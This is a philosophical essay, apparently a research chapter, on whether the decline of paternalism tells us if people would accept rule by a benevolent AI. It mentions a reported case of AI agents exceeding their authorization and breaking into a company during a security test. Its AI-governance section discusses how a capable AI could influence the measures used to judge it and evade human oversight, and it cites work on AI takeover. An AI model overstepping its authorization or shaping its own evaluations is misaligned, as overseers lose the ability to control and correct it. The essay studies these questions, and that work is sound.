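Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Nudges look like revocable delegation because people can opt out, but the workers never delegated the decision. The method works because most of them leave the default alone, so the right to opt out mainly protects those who notice they have it.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that nudges are too weak and defends outright bans on things like cigarettes. Most smokers want long, healthy lives, and on her view a ban helps them get what they want. She would allow coercive rules only when an activity conflicts with people's long-term goals, the rule works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no alternative is more efficient. This is weak paternalism, since it does not override people's goals.

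Conly's position is a bigger problem for the argument from history than the laws are. A legislature may pass a safety law because insurers lobbied for it, but Conly reached her position by thinking about new evidence on human judgment, which is close to what idealized reflection requires. Her critics can answer that officials have the same biases as everyone else and know less than a smoker does about how much he enjoys smoking. If those critics are right, better information would lead back toward letting people choose. Either way, her argument doesn't support letting a ruler choose people's ends for them.

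### The return of civil commitment

American state mental hospitals held about 559,000 patients in 1955. New drugs, changes in federal funding and lawsuits helped empty them, and by 2016 they had fewer than 40,000 beds. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not merely confine someone who was not dangerous and could live safely outside a hospital, alone or with the help of family or friends.

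Some states have since made civil commitment (court-ordered psychiatric confinement or treatment) easier again. In 2023 California widened its grounds for commitment to include severe addiction and an inability to keep oneself safe or get necessary medical care. In 2025 New York extended its commitment law to people whose mental illness leaves them unable or unwilling to meet basic needs such as food and shelter.

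On 24 July 2025, President Trump sought wider use of involuntary commitment through Executive Order 14321, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the attorney general to seek to overturn court precedents and end court-approved settlements that impede the commitment of people with mental illness who are dangerous, or who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves. He also told four departments to consider giving preference in grants to states and cities with stricter policies. The order does not change the grounds for commitment, which state legislatures set within constitutional limits. The National Health Care for the Homeless Council says in *Impact of Civil Commitment Executive Order on the HCH Community* that the order is vague, threatens civil rights and appears to conflict with federal law.

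Confining a man who cannot feed himself is paternalistic if the purpose is to help him rather than to get him off the sidewalk. Trump appealed to both purposes when he promised "humane treatment" in long-term institutions and predicted that it would "restore public order".

Supporters of involuntary commitment can say they have learned from experience. The hospitals closed, but much of the community care that was supposed to replace them was never provided, and some people who would once have lived on a ward now live on the street or in jail. If that is why opinion changed, reflection led people toward paternalism. But many voters also wanted homeless encampments cleared, which they could want whether or not they thought commitment was good for the people living there. The people most likely to be confined had little influence on the decision. The return of commitment is therefore an exception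 to the decline of paternalism, but it is poor evidence of what people would accept for themselves.

### The decline of democracy

Self-government has also declined. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Its data come from V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, for which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries' elections, courts and civil liberties.

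| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of world population in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |

Of the 44 countries now becoming less democratic, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and only 13 still are. The population figures depend heavily on India, which has nearly 1.5 billion people and which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy that holds elections. If India were classified as a democracy, about 56 percent of the world's people would count as living in autocracies. When every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by 10 percent since 2012 and is back where it was in 1995, still far above its level in 1900.

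A country can stop being a democracy without its citizens changing their minds. In November 2020, voters in Myanmar gave Aung San Suu Kyi's party more than 80 percent of the contested seats in parliament. The army seized power three months later, and huge crowds protested. The coup is evidence of what the generals wanted. Nord and colleagues list Myanmar's loss of democracy in 2021 among the steepest one-year declines since 2000, and they attribute most of the others to military coups too.

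Captured elections are no more informative, because the government controls what voters hear or who counts the votes. Governments censor the media in 32 of the 44 declining countries and repress civil society in 30. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the authorities declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with just over half the vote but did not publish results by polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate with more than twice Maduro's votes.

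El Salvador is harder to explain away. Nayib Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, although the constitution barred consecutive terms. He had suspended some civil liberties and imprisoned tens of thousands of suspected gang members, and murders had fallen steeply. Most voters apparently cared more about safety than about limits on his power, which may fit the responses in Chu and colleagues' experiment. But nobody asked them to give up the right to elect their president.

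Opinion polls also suggest that people's tolerance for a strong leader depends on who the leader is. In 2021 and 2023, fairly few supporters of either major American party approved of a strong leader who bends the rules. By 2025, with Trump back in office, more Republicans did (Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026)). If this support changes with the president, it is unlikely to reflect a considered judgment about self-government.

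Support for rule by experts is closer to paternalism, and Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that it has grown in many countries since 2017. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of Americans, 56 percent agreed that ordinary people lack the information to make good decisions on many policies, but 61 percent thought the people, rather than experts or elites, should make most political decisions. At least 17 percent therefore agreed with both statements. These respondents may value self-government enough to accept worse decisions, or they may distrust the experts. The poll gives some reason to suspect distrust, since 80 percent thought the rich and powerful had captured political institutions.

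Few modern autocrats openly defend paternalism. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, 57 of which hold multiparty elections for the executive, however unfair. A ruler who rigs an election still claims that the people chose him. Colonial governors claimed that the people were not fit to choose, and that claim has not regained its old respectability even though democracy has declined.

### Laws that voters impose on themselves

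Someone who believes that paternalism declined can argue that the exceptions are not really paternalistic. Elected legislatures passed the seat-belt laws, and most of the adults who have to wear the belts can vote. A driver who knows that he is too lazy to buckle up may vote for a fine to control himself. He has then helped impose the rule, so it is no more paternalistic toward him than an alarm clock he sets. The repeal of the helmet laws supports this argument, because it shows that voters could get rid of a safety rule they disliked.

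A motorcyclist who voted against a helmet law is still being made to wear a helmet for his own good, even if the law was passed democratically. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) warns against treating democracy as freedom from rule by others, because each citizen is subject to laws that mostly reflect other people's wills. Democracy's distinguishing feature is "symmetrical subjection", in which nobody has legal power over another person that the other lacks over them.

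Rousseau seems to offer a way around this. He held that each citizen shares in a "general will" aimed at the common good, and that citizens who vote conscientiously will usually discover what it requires. On his view, a person in the minority was mistaken about the general will, so in obeying the majority she obeys only herself. Estlund points out that this argument, if sound, doesn't depend on democracy. Voting is just Rousseau's method of finding out what the general will requires, so citizens would be equally free under an oracle or a wise elite that found out more reliably. If Rousseau's argument shows that safety laws are self-imposed, it also shows that rule by a sufficiently wise elite would be.

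The outvoted motorcyclist has an equal vote, and the law applies to every other rider too. This answers a complaint about status, since nobody has singled him out as inferior, but it gives him little authorship of the law. The answer does not work for children. Australian adults imposed the social media restriction on people who could not vote and had no equal power over adults. It also does not work for most people facing civil commitment. They may be able to vote, but commitment laws single out a small minority, and most of the voters who support them do not expect to be committed themselves.

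### True and false claims of incompetence

Paternalism may have declined only toward people who were falsely claimed to be incompetent. Colonial officials underestimated Indians, husbands underestimated their wives, and California's rehabilitation agency underestimated Ed Roberts. As people learned that such claims were false, the arrangements that depended on them lost their justification. Paternalism toward children survived because the claim that children are incompetent is largely true. This account explains the mixed record better than a general decline does. General Comment No. 1 is an exception because it rejects substituted decision-making even for people who really cannot decide, but few governments have followed it fully.

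This explanation preserves the trend but removes most of the support it gives to the argument from history. If people rejected benevolent rule because the rulers were not in fact better judges, they corrected a factual mistake about who qualified without rejecting the principle that a much better judge may rule. A ruler who really was a much better judge would satisfy that principle, and the history of false claims would only be a reason to check that ruler's claim carefully.

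Estlund suggests that paternalism can be justified when someone falls below a threshold of competence and another person would avoid sufficiently serious mistakes by taking over. Being the better judge is not enough. Suppose Ruth manages her money tolerably well. A brilliant investor could manage it far better, but he is not entitled to take control of her salary, because she is above the threshold. One could object on these grounds that if ordinary adults are above it too, nobody may take over their personal decisions, however large the gap in competence.

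Political decisions are harder to protect in this way, because a voter also helps to rule other people. Estlund thinks this makes the claim to a vote much weaker than the claim to run one's own life, so a gap in competence might override it more easily. One possible defense he sees is that a seat-belt law passed by equal voters leaves them equally subject to one another, so accepting the law does not commit anyone to accepting unequal power. He concludes only that defenders of democracy have to answer the challenge, not that better judges should rule.

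The threshold for competence could also move. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Wikler, who observed that people with mild intellectual disabilities may seem perfectly capable on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to the city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. If some people greatly enhanced their intelligence and rearranged society again, everyone else might become incompetent too. Wikler concluded that the enhanced would then be entitled to take away other people's rights for humanitarian reasons. Hanson asks paternalists whether they would accept being ruled by such minds.

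*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends the opposite answer, arguing that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the incompetent for their own good but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to normal adults. Its defenders still need a reason to keep the threshold for competence where it is once normal adults can no longer manage safely. The UPIAS view of disability suggests that people who build a world others cannot cope with should first make it easier to cope with. That reason is strong if a simpler bank account or a patient adviser would be enough, but weak if the decisions have become too difficult for any amount of help.

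History is a poor guide to how people would respond to a ruler who really was far more competent than they are, because so many of the rulers who claimed to be were wrong. The case of the American motorcyclists comes closer to a test than most, because legislators were right that helmets save lives and many riders still refused to let them decide. But the legislators were right about only one risk, and they had no special insight into how much these riders valued riding without a helmet.

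## Whether moral reflection produced the change

Where paternalism declined, the decline supports the argument from history only if people changed their minds for reasons that would hold up on reflection. An empire can give up its colonies because it has run out of money, while everyone in the capital still thinks it had a right to them.

The American philosopher Michael Huemer makes the most ambitious case that people learned something about morality. His paper *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true and that people can know some of them. Opponents known as debunkers trace moral beliefs to genes, culture and emotion, and argue that these beliefs would match the moral facts, if there are any, only by luck. Huemer replies that debunkers cannot explain the history of moral opinion.

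### Huemer's argument from convergence

By liberalism Huemer means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects each person's dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks societies have been moving toward it for thousands of years, and fastest in the last two hundred. His evidence covers war, murder, torture, execution, slavery, racism, sexism, democracy and colonial rule. In 1300 about 35 in every 100,000 Europeans died by murder each year, compared with about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half were when he wrote. (He thought democracy was poised to take over the rest of the world, which V-Dem's figures for 2025 do not bear out.)

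On colonization, he points out that conquest used to bring a ruler glory. He says nobody held sit-ins against Genghis Khan because Khan would have executed someone like Gandhi at once. He thinks the British could have kept their empire by force, and that it collapsed because they "had a conscience".

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Many societies have become more liberal on many different issues.
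2. This does not look like chance, because the changes fit a single coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every country.
3. Biological evolution is too slow to explain it. Americans did not lose a gene for racism in the 1960s.
4. Culture alone does not explain it either, because the question is why cultures changed. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but then something else must explain why women won the vote and torture fell out of favor in the same period, and the coincidences pile up.
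5. If liberal values are correct and people have some ability to recognize moral truths, we should expect societies to converge on them slowly, much as astronomers in Japan and Egypt have come to agree about the age of the Earth.
6. So the best explanation is that people have gradually come to see that liberalism is correct.

Huemer also describes how this could happen without anyone being especially wise. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbors and notice some of their society's mistakes. They seldom get far ahead of their society. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents, and many are writers or political leaders, so they shift opinion a little and the next generation starts from there. Huemer considers the objection that moral facts cannot cause anyone to believe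 in them, and replies that numbers don't cause anything either, yet people know mathematics.

Even if all of this is right, it gives only limited support to the argument from history. Huemer's liberals oppose "gratuitous" coercion, and a paternalist will say his coercion has a purpose. The liberals' belief in moral equality counts most clearly against rule that treats some people as inferior. A trend toward liberalism in this sense is therefore better evidence for the equal-status explanation than for authorship.

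### Explanations that do without moral truth

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts that much of the trend is real and explains it by two linked processes, neither of which requires anyone to recognize a moral truth. His account starts earlier in history than Huemer's. Anthropologists have never recorded a group of nomadic foragers in which one man could give orders to another. Cofnas infers that early humans overthrew domineering males like those that still rule chimpanzee groups, and that hierarchy returned when farming made large populations possible. Modern liberalism would then be partly a return to an older arrangement that most people had always preferred because they dislike being dominated.

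The first of Cofnas's processes is self-interest. Oppressed people demand better treatment when they get the chance, and one group's success encourages the next. In Massachusetts, an enslaved woman named Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the 1780 state constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries, if they had discovered a moral truth about equality, did not apply it to the people they enslaved. He concludes that they were acting in their own interest, and he sees no reason to think the groups who followed had a different motive.

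The second process is pacification. As a society gets richer and its government gets better at preventing violence, people have less reason to fear one another. Cruelty shocks them more because they see less of it, and they find it easier to empathize with strangers. Cofnas does not think empathy is a guide to objective truth, because empathy evolved to help animals look after relatives and partners who would return the favor.

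Cofnas cites an Auyana man in New Guinea, then under Australian rule, who said that "life was better since the government had come" because he could eat without looking over his shoulder and leave his house in the morning without fear of being shot. Cofnas tells the story to show that people never liked living with constant violence. But the man was also welcoming colonial rule because it kept the peace. A single remark is slight evidence. Still, if self-interest drove the liberal trend, we should expect many people to have judged their rulers as he did, by whether they were safer.

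Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies that Cofnas has answered only moral realists like Huemer, who believes that moral facts do not depend on what anybody wants. In an older tradition, going back to Thomas Hobbes, moral facts are facts about how people can best achieve their own ends. If that tradition is right, people who pursue their long-term interests intelligently are tracking moral truth. Slaves are better off free, and slaveholders who can expect a revolt have reason to give way before it comes. Arvan admits that a particular king or slaveholder may profit from oppression until he dies. His reply matters even if Hobbes's view of morality is wrong, because it shows that a person can act from interest and still be thinking well.

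Cofnas also discusses the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who denies that Huemer's trends were independent of one another. Opponents of slavery and racism were often the same people, and campaigners for one cause borrowed the language of another. Governments influenced each other by example, negotiation and force. Many societies also lived through the same world wars and developed the same kind of industrial economy, so they faced similar problems and adopted similar rules. Hopster relies on Nigel Pleasants's historical work on slavery. People had argued against slavery long before abolitionists succeeded, but Pleasants found that the campaign needed a practical alternative, which wage labor eventually supplied.

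Hopster also gives moral reasoning a role, but a different one than Huemer does. He appeals to what Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call consistency reasoning. Someone who condemns dogfighting but eats factory-farmed meat can be asked what the difference is, and if she can't find one, she has to change her mind about one or the other. Many campaigns for equal rights worked this way, by asking people to extend to others what they already claimed for themselves. People could feel this pressure without having an intuition of moral truth. However, a person can also become consistent by caring less about dogs, so something else has to explain why people usually extended rights rather than withdrawing them.

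Hanson, the economist who asked paternalists about rule by superior minds, thinks rising wealth produced the change instead. *Testing Moral Progress* points out that one of the two main ways in which national values vary is closely correlated with average wealth. Countries acquire more liberal values as they get richer, and these values spread suddenly when wealth jumps. Huemer had dismissed a similar idea partly because the aristocrats of the past were rich and illiberal. Hanson answers that the effect depends on the wealth of the society. Fertility follows the same pattern, since people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number.

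In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer (2023) denies that there is any convergence to explain. He thinks people everywhere already share the same basic values, and that most apparent moral disagreements are about nonmoral facts. If so, the decline of paternalism may also have been a correction of factual mistakes about who was competent, as the survival of paternalism toward children suggests.

### Which causes would survive reflection

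Huemer and his critics disagree about whether the causes of moral change track moral truth. The test for the argument from history is instead whether people would have made the same change after idealized reflection. Several of the proposed causes played some part in decolonization, and they differ greatly in how well they meet this test.

| Cause | Example from decolonization | Is it evidence of what people would want on reflection? |
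|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Naoroji spent decades asking Britain to reform its rule of India, then called for self-government | Yes, because full information includes what he learned |
| Removing inconsistency | Enoch Powell told the House of Commons in 1959 that Britain could not keep one standard at home and another in Africa | Yes, if people did not simply lower the standard at home |
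| Interest of the ruled | Colonial subjects resisted forced labor and the seizure of land | Yes, but mainly about bad rulers |
| Interest of the rulers | Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked in 1957 for something like a profit and loss account for each colony | No |
| Imitation | Kwame Nkrumah modeled his 1950 campaign of strikes and boycotts in the Gold Coast on Gandhi's | Little, unless the imitators examined what they copied |
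| Power of liberal states | In 1949 the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands over its war in Indonesia | No |

Even if moral reflection did not produce the decline of paternalism, it would not necessarily reverse it. Colonies that demanded independence largely because India had could still be right, but their demands don't show what people in each colony thought for themselves. However, people who copy a tactic have not necessarily copied the grievance, and Nkrumah's followers had grievances of their own.

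The self-interest of the rulers and of the ruled has to be considered separately. A Dutch minister who gives up Indonesia to keep American aid has not changed his view of colonial rule. An Indonesian who wants the Dutch to leave because they exploit her has a reason that more information would not remove, and Arvan is right that acting on it can be rational. Self-interest can therefore pass the test of reflection, but on its own it supports only the distrust or competence explanation.

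It is harder to tell whether empathy and wealth worked through reflection. Cofnas points out that empathy evolved to help relatives and partners. This matters to whether empathy detects objective moral facts, but much less to what people would value on reflection, because most people who learn where their empathy came from are glad to keep it. Wealth might have helped people reflect by giving them the time and security to think. It might also have changed their tastes without any reflection, as it changed how many children they had.

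### Crawford on what empires could defend

In *Argument and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist Neta Crawford (2002) makes the fullest case that ethical arguments, rather than power politics or economics, explain why colonial rule ended. Political leaders had claimed since ancient Persia that empire was good for both sides, and colonialism counted as "normal" until the early twentieth century. Crawford observes that even governments that use brute force argue that it was necessary or wise, because they have to persuade their own people and other states, and coercing anyone for long is very expensive. Someone who makes an ethical argument claims that an action is right and that others ought to do it, and tries to persuade them without force.

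Her analysis of practical argument helps to show what changed. A practical argument has a goal, a belief about how to reach it and a conclusion about what to do. Defenders of trusteeship wanted the people of a colony to prosper, believed that those people could not yet manage this by themselves, and concluded that Europeans should govern them. Opponents could attack any of these parts. Naoroji attacked the belief by showing that British rule was making Indians poorer. The governments that supported Resolution 1514 rejected the conclusion, denying that a lack of preparation justified delaying independence even where people were unprepared.

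Portugal shows both the strength and the limits of Crawford's thesis, because argument changed how the government described its colonies, but it took war to make Portugal leave them. In 1951 the dictatorship renamed the colonies "overseas provinces", and after joining the United Nations in 1955 it insisted that it had no dependent territories to report on. It was no longer willing to defend its empire as an empire, but it was still determined to keep it. To do so, it fought wars in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau until April 1974, when army officers tired of the fighting overthrew the regime.

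Crawford acknowledges in her chapter *Alternative explanations, counterfactuals, and causation* that economics and the balance of power offer powerful rival explanations. They are hard to ignore in the case of India. Britain came out of the Second World War deeply in debt, and in 1946 thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. Huemer's claim that Britain still had the power to keep India is doubtful, because the country had nearly 400 million people and the British relied on Indian soldiers and police to govern it.

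The British conscience was not very reliable either. In Kenya in the 1950s, the colonial authorities hanged more than a thousand people and detained tens of thousands while putting down the Mau Mau revolt. In March 1959, guards at the Hola detention camp beat eleven prisoners to death. Powell gave his speech about standards in response, but he was asking the government to accept responsibility for the deaths, not to leave Africa. Iain Macleod became colonial secretary that October and deliberately sped up independence. He later explained that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. He could have said this because he was ashamed of what Britain had done in Kenya or because he could not see how Britain would pay for doing it again elsewhere, and he may well have meant both.

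The cost of empire and the moral arguments against it also affected each other. Britain crushed the Indian rebellion of 1857 at great expense and then took over the government of India from the East India Company. In 1947 it left. Explaining the difference by cost requires knowing how much a government is willing to spend and what it is willing to do to people, and moral arguments influence both. They also make ruling more expensive, because people who think a government has no right to rule them are harder to rule. But Denis Diderot had attacked European colonialism in print in the 1770s, so the arguments alone cannot explain why most of the empires ended between 1945 and 1975. War, debt, and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union explain the timing much better.

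Moral argument, then, probably helped to end colonial rule, and it would probably have taken far longer to succeed against richer and more secure empires. This is enough to defend a weak version of the argument's second step, which requires only that reflection was part of the cause. But ethical arguments against empire included complaints about racism, theft and forced labor, so even if Crawford is right that ethical arguments were decisive, people may not have been persuaded by the value of self-government.

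### Reflection without moral truth

If reflection did cause most of the change, the argument from history does not also need moral realism. Its conclusion is about what people would prefer after idealized reflection, so it is compatible with the objection that Huemer has not proved realism and that the trend therefore might not be leading toward the truth. If careful thinkers keep moving away from paternalism, that is evidence about where careful thinking leads, whether or not there are moral facts. Sauer, who rejects realism, remarks that wheels have improved enormously since prehistory without becoming any more true. Hopster also rejects realism, but his account supports the argument in one respect, because idealized reflection involves both learning from history and becoming more consistent.

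If reflection tracks a moral truth, people who start with different views should end up agreeing; otherwise, their agreement depends on how much they have in common to begin with. In the survey experiments on elections, how much people valued voting depended heavily on where they lived. A critic of realism has less reason to expect that difference to disappear as people think longer.

### Where a trend might stop

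A more serious gap is that the argument has to extend the trend beyond anything people have yet decided. Many countries have lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, and a few have lowered it to 16, but nobody concludes that infants will eventually vote. The spread of belief in moral equality has also been limited. In a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57 percent of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, and 6 percent thought it spent too little. Huemer regards favoring one's compatriots as a bias that is slowly weakening. He may be right, but we cannot tell from the evidence so far whether the trend toward equality has stopped or only paused.

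Hanson raises a mathematical objection to treating a steady trend in opinion as a record of learning. Imagine a woman who thinks it 60 percent likely that ruling people without their consent is wrong even when it benefits them. She is about to hear a debate that she thinks is equally likely to move her to 80 percent or to 40. The average is 60, her current estimate. If she expected the debate to leave her at 80 percent on average, she would already have reason to think that side had good arguments, and should move to 80 now. In general, the probability a rational learner gives a claim today equals the probability she expects, on average, to give it after learning more. Her opinion will therefore change unpredictably, in what statisticians call a random walk. Opinion that moves in the same direction for two centuries does not fit this pattern.

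Huemer can answer that real people are not ideal learners. On his account, their culture biases them, so each generation moves only part of the way toward the view its reasons support, and this would produce a steady trend. But the trend would last only until the bias was gone. To predict that it will continue, we would have to know how much bias against self-government is left, and we can't infer that from the length of the trend so far.

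It is also unclear whether people have come to want less rule by others or only less rule that they never agreed to. Colonies, wives and patients all lived under authority that others had imposed on them, so their victories fit either description. The difference shows when people can choose to let someone else decide. Most of the island territories that voted on independence turned it down, and many patients who want to hear the options still leave the final decision to their doctor. These cases favor the second description, although the islanders' alternatives were often poor.

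Huemer claims only that we have learned some of the ways we should not act, and that we may not quite know how we should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes a similarly cautious consensus emerging among philosophers, that progress is possible but open-ended, local and non-linear. People who reject forced marriage on reflection do not usually reject marriage itself. They want to choose whom they marry and to be able to leave, and people who have rejected imposed rulers might likewise want to choose their government and be able to leave it.

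## Whether the reasons carry over to rule by AI

An objection that is only about dishonest or incompetent rulers would not apply to an AI that governed honestly and well. The table below compares how far the main cases support an objection that goes beyond dishonesty and incompetence. "Strong" marks the explanation that a case supports best, "some" marks one that fits without standing out, and "little" marks one with hardly any support. A dash means the case does not bear on the explanation.

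| Case | Distrust | Competence | Equal status | Authorship | What the case separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative colonies | some | some | some | some | Nothing, because every explanation predicts revolt |
| Women's suffrage | some | some | strong | some | Equal status from the rest, in part, because women asked for what men already had |
| Survey prices for elections | some | some | little | some | Only inequality among citizens from the other motives |
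| Doctors who concealed cancer | little | strong | little | little | Competence from distrust, because most of the doctors meant well |
| UPIAS against expert campaigners | little | some | some | some | Distrust from the rest |
| Gallaudet protest | little | some | strong | little | Equal status from authorship, because students did not ask to elect the president |
| Cash and Counseling | – | strong | – | – | Nothing further, because better care could explain the satisfaction |
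| Motorcycle helmet laws | little | some | little | some | Authorship from equal status, because every rider had to obey |
| Islanders and patients who left decisions to others | – | – | – | against, in part | Authorship from a concern with results, unless they saw themselves as delegating |
| Children | little | strong | little | little | Competence from the rest, because control survived where the claim to know better was mostly true |

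No case strongly supports authorship. UPIAS and the motorcyclists come closest, but neither rejected a ruler they believed to be honest, capable and impartial. Chan and Bagg object to imagining such rulers when the subject is colonialism. But people who want to hand decisions to AI hope to build such a ruler, so the hypothetical case is the relevant one here.

### Whether people could trust it

Assuming that an AI is benevolent rules out the selfishness that made people distrust earlier rulers, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept an actual system. She needs evidence of what the system is trying to do, and a way to remove the system if that evidence proves misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents exceeded their authorization during a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as the evaluation organization METR reported that August. Distrust alone is therefore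 reason enough to refuse rule by present systems.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a more favorable case, in which an AI far more capable than any human institution has authority over one limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties. The AI at least tries to carry out its mandate. Human institutions can override or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically.

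Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct the system or shut it down), freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails. He concludes that the arrangement fails four of them for structural reasons, even though the AI is trying to do its job. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, but he thinks legitimacy and freedom from domination would need new political theory.

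His comparison with central banks shows why trust would be hard to establish. A central bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies to legislators, and politicians can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. If the minutes are uninformative, the other two checks remain, but all three work only if the overseers can judge how well the bank is doing. Overseers who could not judge an AI's performance would lose all three checks at once.

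Rost also distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. People cannot yet inspect an opaque system's reasoning, though better research tools may change that, whereas no human could follow an incomprehensible system's reasoning even with complete access. He expects a superintelligent governor to be incomprehensible, since it would lose its advantage if it had to reason only as people do.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is nearly true by definition that the checks fail when the gap is radical. The open question is whether the gap would have to be that large for an AI governor to be useful. It might not, because a good solution can be much harder to find than to check. Legislators who could not design a city's water system can still find out whether the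 water is clean. They could also use other AI systems as auditors. Rost allows that several systems might check one another, although systems with similar training could share the same faults.

The water is an easy case because anyone can soon measure the results. An AI's policy on population or basic research might not show results for fifty years, and by then nobody could say what would have happened without it. The distrust objection would therefore stop applying in some areas of government long before others.

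### Whether it would know better

Rulers have long claimed, wrongly, to know better than their subjects, which is a reason to start out skeptical of any new ruler who makes the same claim. How much this history should count against an AI depends on what tests the AI has passed.

Suppose that one in ten rulers who claimed superior judgment had it, and that a new claimant takes a test that a superior ruler would pass 95 percent of the time and an ordinary one 10 percent of the time. Passing raises the probability that the claim is true from 10 percent to about 51 percent. Passing a second, independent test of the same kind raises it to about 91 percent. Two good tests can therefore outweigh a very poor historical record. But if the claimant helped to set the test, so that an ordinary ruler would pass 80 percent of the time, passing it once raises the probability only to about 12 percent.

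Colonial governments were in that last position because they wrote the reports on their own performance. An AI could be too. Rost points out that a very capable system could foresee and influence the measures people will use to judge it. It would also change the society it governed, making it hard to work out how people would have fared without it.

Some claims made for machine judgment have already failed independent tests. Judges in Wisconsin used COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret, to estimate how likely defendants were to commit further crimes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult the program if they were warned about its limits, but did not let the score determine a sentence. Rost cites a later study in which COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each defendant.

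COMPAS was a simple statistical model, but a future AI might do very well on tests it had no part in designing. People who rejected their rulers only for judging badly would then have no reason to reject the AI, at least on the questions the tests covered. Those would mostly be questions about means, such as which flood defenses will hold. The doctors who concealed cancer were mistaken about what their patients wanted, which is harder to test. An AI could ask people what they want, or predict it as a patient preference predictor would, but someone would still have to decide how much liberty a given reduction in deaths is worth, and that decision can't be checked against a known answer.

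Rost thinks people could lose even the choice of measures to AI, because the AI might understand better than anyone how well a measure captures what people value. He is partly right, since an AI might know that a country's income figures are a poor guide to whether its people are lonely. But once it has explained this, the people can decide how much loneliness matters to them compared with income.

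A proven advantage would still not establish a right to rule. Estlund calls inferring the right from the advantage the "expert/boss fallacy", and Ruth's brilliant investor would commit it if he took over her salary. Part of the political scientist Robert Dahl's case against rule by wise guardians was that no identifiable group had ever shown the required knowledge and virtue. Rost observes that an AI might have the knowledge, in which case opponents of guardianship would have to rely on their other arguments.

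### Whether it would make anyone inferior

Under colonial rule and the old marriage laws, some people had a higher status than others. An AI that governed everyone by the same rules, like Lovett and Zuehl's lawmaking algorithm, would seem to leave its subjects equal to one another.

The equality would be false if some people controlled the AI. A company that could rewrite the AI's goals would be ruling through it, and everyone else would stand below the company's owners much as colonial subjects stood below the governor. The equality would also be false if the AI managed only some people's lives. A government that assigned AI guardians only to people on welfare would mark them as incompetent, as earlier paternalism did.

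If an AI governs everyone and nobody controls it, the complaint of inferiority depends on whether the AI itself can be a superior. Sailors are not demeaned by having to work around the tides, but an AI ruler would differ from the tides because it would give orders, listen to objections and overrule them. Kolodny's claims against inferiority concern relations between people, however, and it is unclear whether an AI would count as somebody for people to be inferior to. The complaint would be stronger if the AI had interests and a point of view of its own.

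Bales (2024) suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that if AI systems had moral status and outnumbered people in a mixed society, it might be just for the AI systems to have more influence. He adds that this would not make it desirable to create such a society.

Christiano's demand for visible equality raises a different problem, because citizens who cannot follow an AI's reasoning may be unable to tell whether it gives their interests equal weight, even if it does. Simple public rules would help in some areas, such as taxation, where anyone can check that two people with the same income paid the same tax. It would be much harder to check that an AI had weighed a farming village's interests fairly when it decided where to build a reservoir.

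The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that a good ruler can wrong people without ranking them below other humans. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life arbitrarily and you have no control over whether they do. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree even if the master never gives an order. Rost infers that a perfectly benevolent AI would still dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions.

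Bales agrees that power can dominate people even when nobody uses it, but he denies that all power over others takes power away from them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the players train and what positions they play. The coach has a good deal of power over the players, but they have agreed to this, and the coach uses it to improve their skills and careers. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power.

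Most of his paper concerns AI systems that do not care whether humans flourish, so his warnings about them do not apply directly to a benevolent ruler. The example of the coach does apply, and it suggests that what matters is whether people agreed to the AI's power and can withdraw their agreement.

History offers little evidence on whether uncontrolled power is objectionable when the ruler is certain to stay benevolent. Every benevolent master was human and might have turned cruel, or died and left the slaves to a worse heir. People who learned from experience to fear such power would probably also object to an imaginary master who could never change, just as Valentini thinks they object to the imaginary Swedish takeover of Canada. Their objection may be a form of distrust.

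### Whether people want decisions for their own sake

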